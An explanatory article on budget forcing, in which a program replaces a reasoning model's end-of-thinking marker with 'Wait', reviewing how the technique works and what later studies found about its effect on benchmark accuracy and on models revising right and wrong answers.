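# Inserting "Wait" to make reasoning models reconsider

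## What happens when "Wait" is inserted into a model's reasoning?

Many current large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and inserting "Wait" prolongs that reasoning. When the model produces the signal that would end its reasoning, a program replaces the signal with the word "Wait", and the model continues from the altered text. It often re-checks something it has already written, and sometimes it reaches a different answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues described the technique in *s1* in January 2025 as one half of a procedure they called budget forcing, and other researchers have since used it widely to study how models correct themselves.

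### Tokens, traces and the end-of-thinking marker

A language model handles text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It produces them one at a time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the state at step *t* as the question *q* followed by the output so far, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁. From this state the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one and appends it, and the lengthened text is the state for step *t* + 1. Generation stops when the model produces an end token or uses up its allowance. Nothing but the text passes from one step to the next. (Software usually stores intermediate calculations to save time, but these follow from the text and add nothing to it.)

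A model can therefore build on its own earlier output. If it writes that 17 × 6 is 102, it can use the 102 when generating later tokens. Researchers call this written working chain of thought, and a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" will make an ordinary model produce it. Reasoning models produce it by default. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025) describes them as revisiting, backtracking and checking within one long output before giving a final answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding outputs whose final answer a program verifies as correct.

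A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. Special tags enclose the trace, and the closing tag is called the end-of-thinking marker. Once the model generates this marker, the trace ends and the final answer begins. The model assigns the marker a probability, as it does any other token, so the model normally determines the trace's length. It often writes an answer, called an intermediate answer, well before the trace ends.

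### The "aha moment"

Models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning before anyone inserted it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experimental model named R1-Zero. The researchers started with a base model, one trained mainly to continue text, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers and the required layout, but not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Partway through a problem with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. The researchers called the overall change an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the model had developed reflection by itself.

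Later evidence counts against that reading. Liu and colleagues ran the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha" and "wait" in its output before any reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) then traced the word through the training of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models without the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. The word mostly comes from training data. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, the rate rose from 0.04 per thousand tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after a middle phase whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can make the word more frequent once a model already uses it, and one OLMo-3 run ended at about 12 per thousand.

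A model can evidently become much more accurate without learning to use the word "Wait". A model that has learned it tends to re-check its work after "Wait", because the reasoning traces in its training data tend to do the same. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "But", "Hmm" and "Hold on", in several training sets. The median example has 170 of them in OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces, and none in OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations.

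A spontaneous revision is a change of answer or approach that a model makes without an outside cue. These revisions seem to be uncommon, at least in smaller models. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used another language model to screen more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and found mid-course changes of strategy in about 6% of them. Researchers who want to study many revisions therefore have a reason to provoke them.

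### Why a model continues a word it did not write

Provoking reconsideration is easy because the model's state consists only of the text so far. It holds no record of which tokens the model generated and which a program inserted, so the next-token probabilities after an inserted "Wait" are the same as if the model had generated the word itself.

A model that has just generated the end-of-thinking marker was likely to stop there, and would seldom have chosen "Wait" as the next word. The program inserts the word anyway, and the model then continues generating text in its usual way.

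A chat model distinguishes its own words from the user's by their position. Special tokens divide a conversation into turns, and any text in the model's turn counts as the model's output. Tsui showed this with a deliberately silly example, in which the question of what 1 + 1 is was followed by the statement that the answer is 3. When the statement was in the user's turn, the model objected and explained why the answer is 2. When only the header was moved, so that the same statement fell in the model's turn, the model simply ended the turn. An inserted "Wait" relies on the same convention. Inside the trace it reads as the model's own hesitation, whereas in the user's turn it is a message that needs a reply.

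### Budget forcing, step by step

Budget forcing shortens or lengthens a trace from outside the model. The experimenter chooses a token limit *B* for the trace and a number *k* of forced continuations. The program then works as follows.

1. It sends the question to the model and opens the trace. The model generates.
2. If the trace reaches *B* tokens, the program writes the end-of-thinking marker itself and goes to step 5. This is the forced stop.
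3. If the model generates the marker earlier, and the program has made fewer than *k* insertions, it discards the marker and appends "Wait". This is the forced continuation.
4. It sends everything back to the model, meaning the question, the whole trace so far and the new "Wait". The model generates again, and the program returns to step 2.
5. With the marker in place, the model writes its final answer.

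Unless it hits the limit, a run with *k* insertions produces *k* + 1 stretches of reasoning joined by *k* "Waits", and *k* = 0 is the ordinary case. The example in the public *s1* code sets *k* to 1 and *B* to 32,000 tokens, out of a maximum of 32,768, which leaves some room for the answer. Ringel and colleagues tried values of *k* up to 3, with limits of 8,192 and 9,216 tokens, and reserved another 1,024 for the answer. They also tried replacing "Wait" with an artificial token whose numerical representation they had trained for the purpose.

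The number of insertions, *k*, is a poor measure of computation, because after one "Wait" a model may write a single sentence and stop again, or fill pages. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) therefore includes two versions of the procedure. One varies only the number of "Waits". The other fixes an exact token count and keeps appending "Wait" until the trace reaches it, and only then allows the end-of-thinking marker.

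The forced stop has become an ordinary engineering feature. vLLM, a program for running language models, can track the length of a trace and, once it exceeds the budget, change the token scores so that the end-of-thinking marker comes next. This saves money, whereas forcing the model to continue costs more, in the hope of a better answer.

### Counting the r's in "raspberry"

Muennighoff and colleagues illustrated forced continuation with the question "How many r's are in 'raspberry'?" Such questions are difficult for language models because they receive text as tokens, not letters. The model works through the word, counts two r's, and starts to end its reasoning. The program suppresses the end-of-thinking marker and appends "Wait". The model then counts again and gives the correct final answer, three (the r's are the first, seventh and eighth letters).

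The model's first answer, two, is an intermediate answer, and its change to three is an induced revision, a change of answer that follows an inserted cue. Between the two counts, the model received only the word "Wait", with no mention of spelling and no statement that two was wrong.

The example is weak evidence because it is a single run picked for illustration. According to a comment in the *s1* code, the exact sample came from an earlier version of the model. Reproducing it requires loading that version and adding a question mark to the prompt. The paper's systematic evidence is a gain on competition mathematics, from 50% to 57% on AIME 2024.

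Adding "Wait" may work partly because of how Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model. They further trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Around half of the answers in that set are wrong. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the *s1* researchers, concludes that this training taught patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers, and that the model could already reason. If so, "Wait" prompts the model to re-check its work as it learned to do in training, and whether it finds anything depends on the abilities it already had. The raspberry case is consistent with this account but cannot establish it.

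### Where experimenters put the cue

Later studies vary both the position of the cue and its wording, and results from one arrangement need not hold for another.

"Wait" was originally inserted at the point where the model tries to stop reasoning. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) intervenes there up to eight times, rotating through "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" as a precaution against the model repeating one phrase endlessly. *Budget Internalization* (2026) starts with a complete output of Qwen3.5-4B, cuts off the final answer and the end-of-thinking marker, appends "Wait" and has the model continue the trace. The model receives the same text as it would if the stop had been blocked during generation.

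Other experimenters insert "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning, after a step they have chosen, which often contains an error they planted. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the same error into several versions of a trace. In one version, a single "Wait" follows the error. In another, the program closes the trace directly after the error, so the model must answer without further reasoning. Tsui planted errors in the replies of chat models that produce no separate trace, and appended "Wait" there. He argues for planting errors because a mistake a model makes unaided is ambiguous, since the model may lack the knowledge to fix it or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. If the model corrects the identical error when a user presents it, then it has the knowledge. Planting errors makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a planted mistake may be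 easier to spot than one the model makes itself.

The program can also choose the step by measuring the model's confidence. In *Reflective Confidence* (2025), it pauses generation when confidence falls below a threshold, asks for a critique of the partial trace, inserts the resulting correction into the trace and resumes.

The inserted text ranges from the single word "Wait" to whole sentences. The standard cue of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro is "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) lists sixteen phrases, from "Wait" to "There is a mistake," to place after a step already known to be wrong. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), the inserted text expresses uncertainty as a percentage. A model that looks for an error after reading "There is a mistake" has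 been told that one exists, which is not true of a model that reads only "Wait."

Finally, the cue can come after a finished answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the model complete its response, then query it again with the same settings and the cue appended, and compare the accuracy of the two passes.

Asking for a second pass requires the least access, since anyone with a chat window can do it. But the request then arrives as the user's words, and Tsui's example shows how much that can matter. An experimenter who wants to block the end-of-thinking marker, or to write after a chosen step, has to see the actual trace and be able to write in the model's turn. Companies with closed models mostly allow neither. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) relied on summaries of the reasoning for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash because the full traces were not available. Tsui chose mainly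 open models because most closed ones do not let a user write the beginning of the model's reply. Most of the experiments therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models usually have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the strongest closed systems.

### Two questions

The recount in the raspberry run corrected a wrong answer, but it remains open when induced revisions help. The program inserts "Wait" whether or not the answer is right, and a model that reconsiders a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one.

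The other question is whether the model ever believed its first answer, that there were two r's. It is natural to say that it did and then changed its mind. This is the belief interpretation, on which an intermediate answer expresses something the model believes and can revise. It is open to doubt because the recount was triggered by a line of code that would have run the same way if the model had said three.

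## How much accuracy did forced continuation add, and has the gain held up?

Forced continuation raised the original s1 model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved. The same model gained little or nothing on two larger benchmarks. In later tests on other models, the gains were mostly small, and some models lost accuracy. The clearest gains came in models that had stopped early or seldom re-checked their work. Leading developers now offer effort settings that models learn in training. The forced stop, the other half of budget forcing, is still in everyday use.

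### The original results

The first experiments used s1-32B, the Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues had trained further on 1,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. *s1* reports scores on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American secondary-school competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at PhD level.

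Most of the improvement came from the training. Without any intervention, the training raised the Qwen model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows how much one, two and four insertions of "Wait" then added. It includes AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems released shortly after the model.

| Insertions of "Wait" | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
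|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |

The paper's headline scores with budget forcing are 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. No single setting in the table produced all three. The model reached its AIME score only with four insertions of "Wait", and with four its MATH500 score was slightly lower than with none.

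Part of the gain on the two larger benchmarks also came from the forced stop. A model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself and never answers. When the program capped traces at about 30,000 tokens, so that a stuck model had to give its best guess, s1-32B scored 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond with no "Wait" inserted. Compared with those scores, inserting "Wait" twice added nothing on MATH500 and four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

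On AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off at about six insertions. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a repetitive loop. Longer traces also eventually fill the context window, the maximum length of text that a model can process.

### What two problems are worth

A test of 30 problems measures accuracy only coarsely. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of that share, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the gain of 6.7 points.

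That comparison is somewhat too harsh, because s1-32B attempted the same 30 problems with and without "Wait", so we should look at how many answers changed and in which direction. Suppose two answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, both would be improvements one time in four. AIME 2025 strengthens the case a little, since the score rose from 8 problems to 11. Over both years, the model went from 23 correct answers out of 60 to 28. If no answers got worse, all five changes would be improvements by chance one time in 32. But four insertions was the best of the settings tried, and picking the best setting afterwards tends to exaggerate the gain. A real gain on AIME is plausible for this model, but its size is very uncertain.

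In *s1*, training on all 59,000 available examples instead of the selected 1,000 changed the AIME 2024 score by one problem. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was −13.3 to +20.0 points.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores changed significantly from run to run, even when the software always picked the most probable token. Tiny differences in the arithmetic could make two outputs that had agreed for thousands of tokens differ in one and end in different answers. One of the causes they list is continuing an earlier generation, which is what forced continuation does. Some changes of answer after a "Wait" may therefore have nothing to do with the word.

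A week after the first release, the researchers published s1.1, trained on the same 1,000 questions but with new reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Without any insertion, it scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. The better training data thus improved the AIME 2024 score as much as four "Waits" had for the first model, and the AIME 2025 score far more. Adding one or two "Waits" to s1.1 changed neither score, but two raised its GPQA Diamond score from 60.6% to 63.6%, a gain of six correct answers.

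### Three metrics, and a weakness in one of them

Muennighoff and colleagues presented budget forcing mainly as a way to get test-time scaling, meaning accuracy that rises as a model uses more computation to answer. They defined three metrics to compare it with other methods. Let 𝒜 be a set of runs on one benchmark with different amounts of reasoning, and let *f*(*a*) be the accuracy of a run that uses *a* tokens of reasoning.

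- Control is the share of runs whose length stays within limits set in advance, *a*_min ≤ *a* ≤ *a*_max.
- Scaling is the average of the slope (*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*)) / (*b* − *a*) over all pairs of runs with *b* > *a*.
- Performance is the highest accuracy that any run reaches, max *f*(*a*).

On AIME 2024, budget forcing had a control of 100%, a scaling of 15 and a performance of 56.7%. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked much worse, with a control of 40%, a scaling of −24 and a performance of 40.0%, because the model could not reliably count its tokens. Rejection sampling, which regenerates a trace until it is short enough, had a scaling of −35. The researchers suspected that short traces are mostly ones that were on the right track from the start.

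Control is perfect almost by definition, since the researchers usually set only a maximum length and the forced stop enforces it. Performance is the best of several noisy scores. A more serious problem is that the scaling metric pools runs the program cut short with runs it prolonged.

In a hypothetical example, a model left alone reasons for 4,000 tokens and scores 50%. It scores 30% when cut off at 2,000 tokens, 10% when cut off at 1,000, and still 50% when "Wait" extends its reasoning to 8,000. The average slope across the six pairs of runs is about 8.7 points per thousand tokens. By this metric the model scales well, even though "Wait" did not improve its accuracy.

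### Shortening and lengthening apart

In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) examined the two halves of budget forcing separately and concluded that what had happened closely resembled the invented example. The study used AIME 2024 and five models, including s1-32B, for which Wu analysed the published outputs.

To test the effect of shortening, Wu lowered the maximum length step by step in four of the five models, and accuracy fell in all four. The fifth, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, did not stop and answer when instructed to. Two of the four were ordinary chat models with no training on long reasoning traces. One of these was weak at the task even at full length, but its accuracy fell in the same pattern. Problems need solutions of different lengths, so each reduction of the limit forces a premature answer on a few more of them. The chat models began to lose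 correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. Traces from s1-32B were more redundant, and it could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its usual output.

The highest point on such a curve is the accuracy the model already had without interference, although the curve seems to show a model that improves as it thinks longer. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces grew longer during reinforcement learning while its accuracy rose past its earlier best. For s1-32B, the climb to 50% on AIME 2024 came from removing an artificial limit, and only the 6.7 points above that came from "Wait".

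Those last points were unstable. Wu followed s1-32B through seven insertions and found that accuracy rose at the fourth, dropped at the fifth, and then kept fluctuating because the model switched its answer to a single problem back and forth. The model scored 53.3% after both the first and second "Wait", but with the second it solved a new problem and lost the one it had gained with the first. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell at which insertion to stop.

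Wu then tested the other four models with two insertions each, over three runs of the 30 problems (two runs for DeepSeek-V3, after one produced nonsense).

| Model | First answer: accuracy (%) | After one "Wait" (%) | After two (%) | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" (%) | Answers unchanged by the second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
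| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model in the table and the most typical reasoning model, showed no change in accuracy. The first "Wait" changed one of its 90 answers, and the second changed two. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the first "Wait" changed 27 of 90 answers, but the number of correct answers rose by only one. Nearly all of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out.

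Often the model wrote a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated its solution without any new reasoning. In 86.7% of cases for DeepSeek-V3, and 55.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the text after the second "Wait" was identical to the text after the first. Wu tried to break the repetition by choosing tokens much more randomly. The wording varied more, but most of the models became less accurate, and in most cases the answers still rarely changed.

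The study is small, and its evidence for oscillation comes from a handful of problems. Wu tested the four additional models through commercial interfaces, appending "Wait" to a finished output and sending the conversation back. The two chat models had no reasoning trace to extend. These limits weaken the results for individual models more than they weaken the main point, since anyone can plot the shortening curve and see where it ends.

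### The same pattern in a small model

A later experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two halves. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two stages. The first stage used 525 of the s1.1 reasoning traces. The second used reinforcement learning on school word problems, with higher rewards for shorter correct answers. They then tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 such problems. The model reasoned in stretches of 256 tokens, and the program appended "Wait" to start each new one.

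Accuracy rose from 43% with one stretch to 67% with sixteen, but the same model scored 65% uninterrupted, and it used an average of 669 tokens per problem that way, against 2,681 with sixteen stretches. The other versions scored lower with sixteen stretches than uninterrupted. After only the first training stage, the model scored 62% with sixteen stretches and 67% uninterrupted, and the original model scored 52% and 58%. Most of the rise therefore recovered accuracy lost to the 256-token limit. The second training stage did help the model reach its best accuracy with far fewer tokens.

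### Tests on models trained to reason at length

The s1 model learned to reason by imitating traces. Its developers left open whether forced continuation would work better on a model trained with reinforcement learning. Several groups have since tried it on such models or on models distilled from them (trained on their outputs).

The results depend on how the model was trained. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* compares several methods of further training a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. With the paper's own method, accuracy held up better than with the alternatives through two, four and six insertions, then dipped at eight. With one of the alternatives, it declined from the start. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training method made little difference to the effect of the insertions. *Does Thinking More always Help?* also describes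 early gains followed by a decline across several models.

Two groups replaced the technique with other ways to prolong reasoning. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, forced two distilled models to produce many more thoughts, and accuracy became unstable and fell. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, left budget forcing out of their main comparison because it made reasoning models perform worse. Their own method clears the context each time the model fills 8,000 tokens, and the model then continues from the question and about the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning.

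This second method made long reasoning useful. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in this way for up to 24,000 tokens, and its accuracy kept rising when they allowed it 128,000. It solved some AIME 2025 problems only after about 140,000 tokens. Models trained in the ordinary way levelled off at their training limits, but applying the same resets to one of them without retraining raised its accuracy by nearly 4 points. A small model can evidently benefit from much longer reasoning, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the failures of forced continuation.

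*Budget Internalization* studies what happens when developers train a model by reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on output length, as they usually do to save money. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, became much better than the original model at that length. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, however, it scored 30.2 points lower than the original on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Its outputs still averaged only about 5,000 tokens, while the original model's averaged 27,000.

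If the trained model had merely learned to stop too soon, inserting "Wait" should have restored its accuracy. The researchers inserted it up to four times, which added about 2,600 tokens per problem on AIME but left accuracy unchanged. The trained model had scored about 9 points below the original on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and "Wait" raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on the first and 5.0 points on the second. When the researchers also applied the 4,000-token limit to the longer traces, accuracy on AIME fell by 36.1 points, presumably because few traces still reached an answer before the limit.

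The researchers concluded that the training had compressed the model's reasoning as well as teaching it to stop early. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the experiment never compared the two models at similar reasoning lengths. Even after four insertions, the trained model's outputs were less than a third as long as the original model's. The result does show that inserting "Wait" four times is a weak way to get a model to reason at length.

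### Where it still helps

Other results are more favourable. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes a way of training models to try again and verify their answers. It tests forced continuation on a model with that training and on one that had only had reinforcement learning. Each model first had about 4,000 tokens, then the program added a phrase asking for another attempt and allowed about 4,000 more. On multiplication problems, the accuracy of the model with reinforcement learning alone rose from 24.6% to 31.4%. The accuracy of the model trained to try again rose only from 35.2% to 36.6%, probably because it already made several attempts without prompting. Some of the improvement came from the added phrase interrupting models that were repeating the same reasoning in a loop.

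*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models stopped reasoning earlier when the researchers placed difficult olympiad problems in a long input than when the models saw the problem alone. Appending "Wait, let's check everything again." to the finished traces made both tested models more accurate. Accuracy rose more when the researchers also removed the long input before letting the model continue, and the models then reviewed their solutions for longer.

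Together with s1.1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, these cases suggest that forced continuation helps most when a model has not already checked its work. That would explain why the gain tends to shrink as training improves. This is only a tendency, because the experiments differ in models, tasks and wording, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained little even though it had no training in long reasoning. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests how well the technique carries over to other model families, including non-reasoning models. It also finds that the technique helps in some cases and not in others.

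### What current models use instead

Users of current models can usually choose how much the model reasons. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings. A model learns in training to reason briefly at a low setting and at length at a high one, so no program has to interfere with its trace. Research with open-weight models uses such settings too. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) has a model reason in rounds, passing a summary from each round to the next, and sets OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models to high effort for the reasoning and medium effort for the summaries.

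The range of such a setting can be much larger. In an early example from the comparison table in *s1*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low effort, about the same as s1-32B with four "Waits", then 75.8% at medium and 83.8% at high. Wu's distinction applies here too, because low effort is a deliberately shortened mode and part of the rise from low to high may only undo the shortening. This matters little to users, who get the accuracy from the high setting without having to guess how many insertions to make.

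The model needed training to follow a stated token budget. In *Budget Internalization*, a sentence at the start of the trace told the original Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4,000 tokens for reasoning. Its average output fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and its accuracy on AIME stayed at 76.1%. In a version trained with that sentence, the sentence reduced output from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

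Forced continuation is now used mainly in research, while the forced stop is more established in practice. According to The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running language models cheaply, some models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, accept a reasoning budget directly, but many strong open models still have no reliable way to set one. For those models, serving software such as vLLM can force a stop.

Ending the reasoning trace just before the token limit, so that the model has room to answer, can raise accuracy a lot. With about 4,100 tokens in total, the original Qwen3.5-4B answered 4.0% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, because it was nearly always still reasoning when it ran out of tokens. Closing the trace at 4,096 tokens and leaving 16 for the answer raised its accuracy to 60.3%. On AIME, the same intervention raised accuracy only from 0.6% to 9.4%, as expected if most of those problems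 need more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

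## Why can more forced reconsideration lower accuracy?

Inserting "Wait" can lead a model to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to abandon, so the same tendency to revise can help a weak model and harm a strong one. This can explain why a single "Wait" lowers accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy often rises after the first few insertions and then falls. Researchers have proposed that the later fall occurs because the answers become more random, or because flawed reasoning accumulates in the trace and misleads the model.

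### Repairs and damage

An example in *Does Thinking More always Help?* shows both effects. A family adopts 7 kittens, one of its cats has three times that many, and another cat has 12. A small reasoning model first answered 33, which leaves out the adopted kittens, and corrected itself to 40 after a "Wait". When the program kept the model reasoning for at least 2,048 tokens, the model made the same correction but kept reconsidering. It finally wrote "I think I've spent enough time on this" and answered 33.

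Let *A* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before the intervention. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate *d* is the share of right answers that become wrong. The new accuracy is

*A*′ = *A* + (1 − *A*)*r* − *Ad*.

Accuracy therefore rises only if *r*/*d* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). At 50% accuracy, *r* only has to exceed *d*. At 90%, *r* has to be more than nine times *d*, and at 99%, more than 99 times *d*.

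If the model reconsiders repeatedly and both rates stay constant, its accuracy after *t* rounds is

*A*ₜ = *L* − (1 − *r* − *d*)ᵗ(*L* − *A*₀), where *L* = *r*/(*r* + *d*).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in slightly different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. As long as *r* + *d* is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards the limit *L*, so a model that starts above *L* gets worse with every round. The starting accuracy does not affect the limit.

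Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. Its predictions, based on rates measured in a single round, closely matched the actual accuracy over five rounds. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. In these experiments the model saw only its latest answer. The researchers leave open whether the theory extends to long reasoning traces, where a model can see all its earlier attempts.

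The formula also shows how much accuracy is lost by continuing past the first correct answer. If a judge who knew the right answers stopped the process there, *d* would be zero and accuracy would climb towards 100%.

### A forced second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran an experiment large enough to estimate both rates well. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning and saved 20 versions along the way. Each version answered the MATH-500 problems eight times at each of four temperatures (a setting for how randomly the software picks tokens), and then answered again with their cue to reconsider. Over these 320,000 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass repaired 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500.

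A wrong first answer was barely more likely to become right (23.3%) than a right one was to become wrong (22.8%). Repairs still outnumbered spoiled answers by more than two to one, because about 217,000 of the first answers were wrong and only about 103,000 were right. The gain therefore came mostly from there being more wrong answers to change.

With the same rates, a model that starts at 90% accuracy would fall to about 72% after one round, because out of 1,000 answers it would repair 23 of the 100 wrong ones and spoil 205 of the 900 right ones. After three rounds it would be at 57%. Over the same three rounds, the original model would rise from 32% to 48%, because both models approach the same limit of about 51%.

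The second pass was still better than a simple repetition. If the model had just answered every question again in the same way, it would have repaired about as many answers as it spoiled. Instead, it repaired 27,000 more than it spoiled, a difference far too large to be chance.

The cause of the surplus is less clear. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report no second pass without the cue, so their results can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of asking twice. They also don't make clear whether the model saw its first answer during the second pass. If it did, it may have used its second 750-token allowance to finish solutions that had run out of tokens. If it didn't, the second pass was a new attempt with a different prompt rather than a reconsideration.

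### Why the rates need not carry over

The example of a model at 90% accuracy assumes that a much better model would correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at the same rates as the weaker model. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's other results show that this assumption is unsafe. The table gives the rates implied by their counts and the accuracy at which the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers would be equal.

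| Model and task | First pass (%) | Repair rate *r* (%) | Damage rate *d* (%) | Balance point *r*/(*r* + *d*) (%) | Second pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 9.7 | 7.2 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 55.1 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

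On crossword clues, the model changed 62% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 7% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose slightly because so few answers had been right at first. The model corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 wrong, and these numbers are close to equal, roughly as one would expect if it had guessed again.

Of the two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B started with the higher accuracy and gained 6 points, while Llama 3.1-8B lost 4. Applying the 1.5B model's rates to them would have given a predicted loss of 2 points for Qwen and a predicted gain of 3 for Llama, the wrong direction in both cases.

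The repair rate may fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to self-correct than the shallow errors weaker models make. The damage rate can fall too. In Wu's tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept nearly all its answers after a "Wait", so its accuracy could barely change in either direction.

Models that rarely abandon right answers may also rarely correct wrong ones. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compares models that write their answers freely with models that choose from a list. In multiple-choice tasks, the models kept right answers from round to round but were also slow to change wrong ones. In free generation, they revised more readily and made more harmful revisions. Accuracy did not rise consistently over repeated rounds in either format.

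### Reconsidering only the doubtful answers

A program could protect right answers by inserting the cue only where the model is probably wrong. If it selects a share *s* of the wrong answers and a share *u* of the right ones, the condition for a gain becomes *sr*/(*ud*) > *A*/(1 − *A*). Selecting wrong answers at a much higher rate than right ones can therefore make up for a low ratio of repairs to damage.

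d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used the model's uncertainty as the rule. At each step they computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. They averaged this over the first output. For the fifth of MATH-500 outputs with the highest entropy, the second pass raised accuracy from 19.7% to 35.1%. For the rest, it rose from 35.9% to 41.8%.

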